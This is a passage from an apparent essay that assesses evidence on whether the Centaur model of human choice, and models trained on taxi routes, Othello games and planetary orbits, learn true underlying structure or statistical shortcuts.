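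Other critics tested where the predictions come from. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. An invented example shows how much such patterns can be worth. Suppose people press the same key as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time. A rule that knows only this would score

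$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.50$$

That is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56, though the rule contains nothing about rewards or the purpose of the task. If people repeated their choices 85 per cent of the time, the rule would score 0.42 and beat Centaur's average too.

Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat the cognitive models even with no task in its input, and did worse than them on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, altering the input in three ways on the four tasks where Centaur had done best:

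- They removed the instructions but kept the record of trials.
- They removed everything except the keys pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained.

When Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks and unmodified Llama on two. When they left only the keys, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Centaur always did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of what they had removed. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

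Doing well without instructions is weak evidence for that conclusion. A person could work out most of the task from sentences in the record of trials, such as one giving the number of points the other choice would have earned. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* reports that, in a related kind of test, people given irrelevant instructions ignored them and did well, just as models do. When the instructions were deliberately misleading, people followed them and models did not.

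The misleading condition is therefore more informative, but Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants did, and the participants had read the original instructions. Once the record includes someone pressing I, a good predictor should stop predicting J every time. A fairer test would give people new instructions, such as to lose as many points as possible, and check whether Centaur predicts how their choices change.

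The test with only the keys avoids both problems. Success on this test has to come from patterns in the choices, and it supports Xie and Zhu's explanation for at least two tasks. Binz and colleagues' own results also fit that explanation. In two experiments, Centaur's predictions were better than the estimated noise ceiling, which Binz and colleagues attribute to the model's ability to use context.

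Other results from Binz and colleagues suggest that choice patterns are not the full explanation. When they fed Centaur its own previous choices instead of human ones, it earned an average of 54.1 points on a slot-machine task, close to people's 52.8. A rule that only repeated keys would have no way to find the better machine. Centaur also reproduced the range of human strategies in a second task. Most plausibly, Centaur responds to rewards and also uses habits in people's choices, in proportions that vary by task. How much each contributes to the average of 0.44 is still unclear.

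### Centaur's internal states

Binz and colleagues claim that training on choices made Centaur's internal representations more like human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted activity from each model's activations, then tested it on a separate part of the scan. Centaur's activations predicted the activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared.

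Centaur had been trained on other versions of this task, so its activations may track rewards and earlier choices more clearly than Llama's do. Brain activity also reflects rewards and choices, so a regression could use this shared information even if Centaur and people process it differently. Braun and colleagues' simulations of predicting one network from another suggest a similar problem.

A second test used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences unrelated to the training experiments. Centaur's correlation was higher by 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that training had not damaged an existing match, and the result suggests it had not. It is very weak evidence that the representations became more human-like in general.

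They also predicted nearly four million response times from how uncertain each model was about the choice. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 per cent when based on Llama's and 77 per cent when based on the cognitive models'. These figures include variance that the statistical model attributes to differences between groups of responses. Response times can be evidence about internal steps, but they made these predictions by applying an equation to each model's output, as in the theory that Pylyshyn thought psychologists would reject.

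### A model that gives directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues examined what accurate prediction fails to show about a model, using cases where the correct structure is known. They trained models on sequences of turns through New York's streets, based on taxi journeys. The correct state is the taxi's current position, which determines the possible turns.

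Accuracy in predicting the next turn is a poor test of whether a model keeps track of a taxi's position. In a city with a square grid of 100 by 100 junctions and two-way streets, a model with no information about the taxi's position could treat all four directions as possible at every junction. It would be wrong only at the edges, where 400 of the 40,000 moves are impossible, so it would score 99 per cent.

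Vafa and colleagues therefore built two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem:

1. The compression test takes two routes to the same junction and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
2. The distinction test takes routes to different junctions and checks whether the model allows different continuations where the real streets do.

The model of the imaginary city treats all routes alike, so it would pass the first test perfectly but fail the second. A model that memorised each route separately might fail the first test and pass the second.

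One of the New York models was trained on random walks through the streets. It scored 100 per cent on compression when the test covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it covered longer continuations. After two routes to the same corner, the model allowed the same next turns but often different longer continuations, which a test of only the next turn would have missed.

As with finite machines, the tests detect only internal differences that affect the output. A transformer can refer back to the whole route, so two routes to the same corner will nearly always produce different internal states. The compression test shows whether that difference affects later turns.

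Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with two existing models that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. By their measures, only the model trained on synthetic games had recovered the true state of the game. When they replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves, that model still made almost no illegal moves, while the model trained on championship games failed immediately. Games between experts rarely reach odd positions, so a model can predict them well without learning a rule that covers every position.

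### Orbits without Newton's forces

The newer test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, looks at what a model learns easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they give a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the model's internal processing is organised around the true state of the world, its predictions about new cases should follow that state.

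Their main case is a model trained to predict the orbits of planets. Newton explained orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. Predicting an orbit doesn't require this law. Take a planet on a circular orbit and record its position, measured from the star, at equal intervals. If it moves through an angle $\theta$ each time, then

$$p_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\, p_t - p_{t-1}$$

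With $\theta$ at 60 degrees, $2\cos\theta$ is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. From (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the rule gives (−0.5, 0.87), which is correct. The angle can be calculated from earlier positions, and the rule uses neither mass nor force. Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, but that rule doesn't need mass or force either.

The trained model predicted orbits very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict forces and searched for a formula that described its predictions. The formula they found made no sense as a law of force, and the probe showed no bias towards Newtonian mechanics in the model.

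This result concerns how the model's information is organised more than whether the model has it. Three successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's acceleration, so an accurate orbit model has access to most of what it needs. But this model did not have that information in a form from which it readily learned the right law. The result could also depend on how the researchers trained the model on forces and how many examples they gave it. The probe is still useful in practice, because models that did better on such probes also did better when researchers tuned them for new tasks that relied on the same structure.

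However, Newton's law is a physicist's standard, which people often fail to meet, as in Howard's experiments with falling rings. An orbit model that fails the Newton test may capture physics poorly yet be no less like a person.
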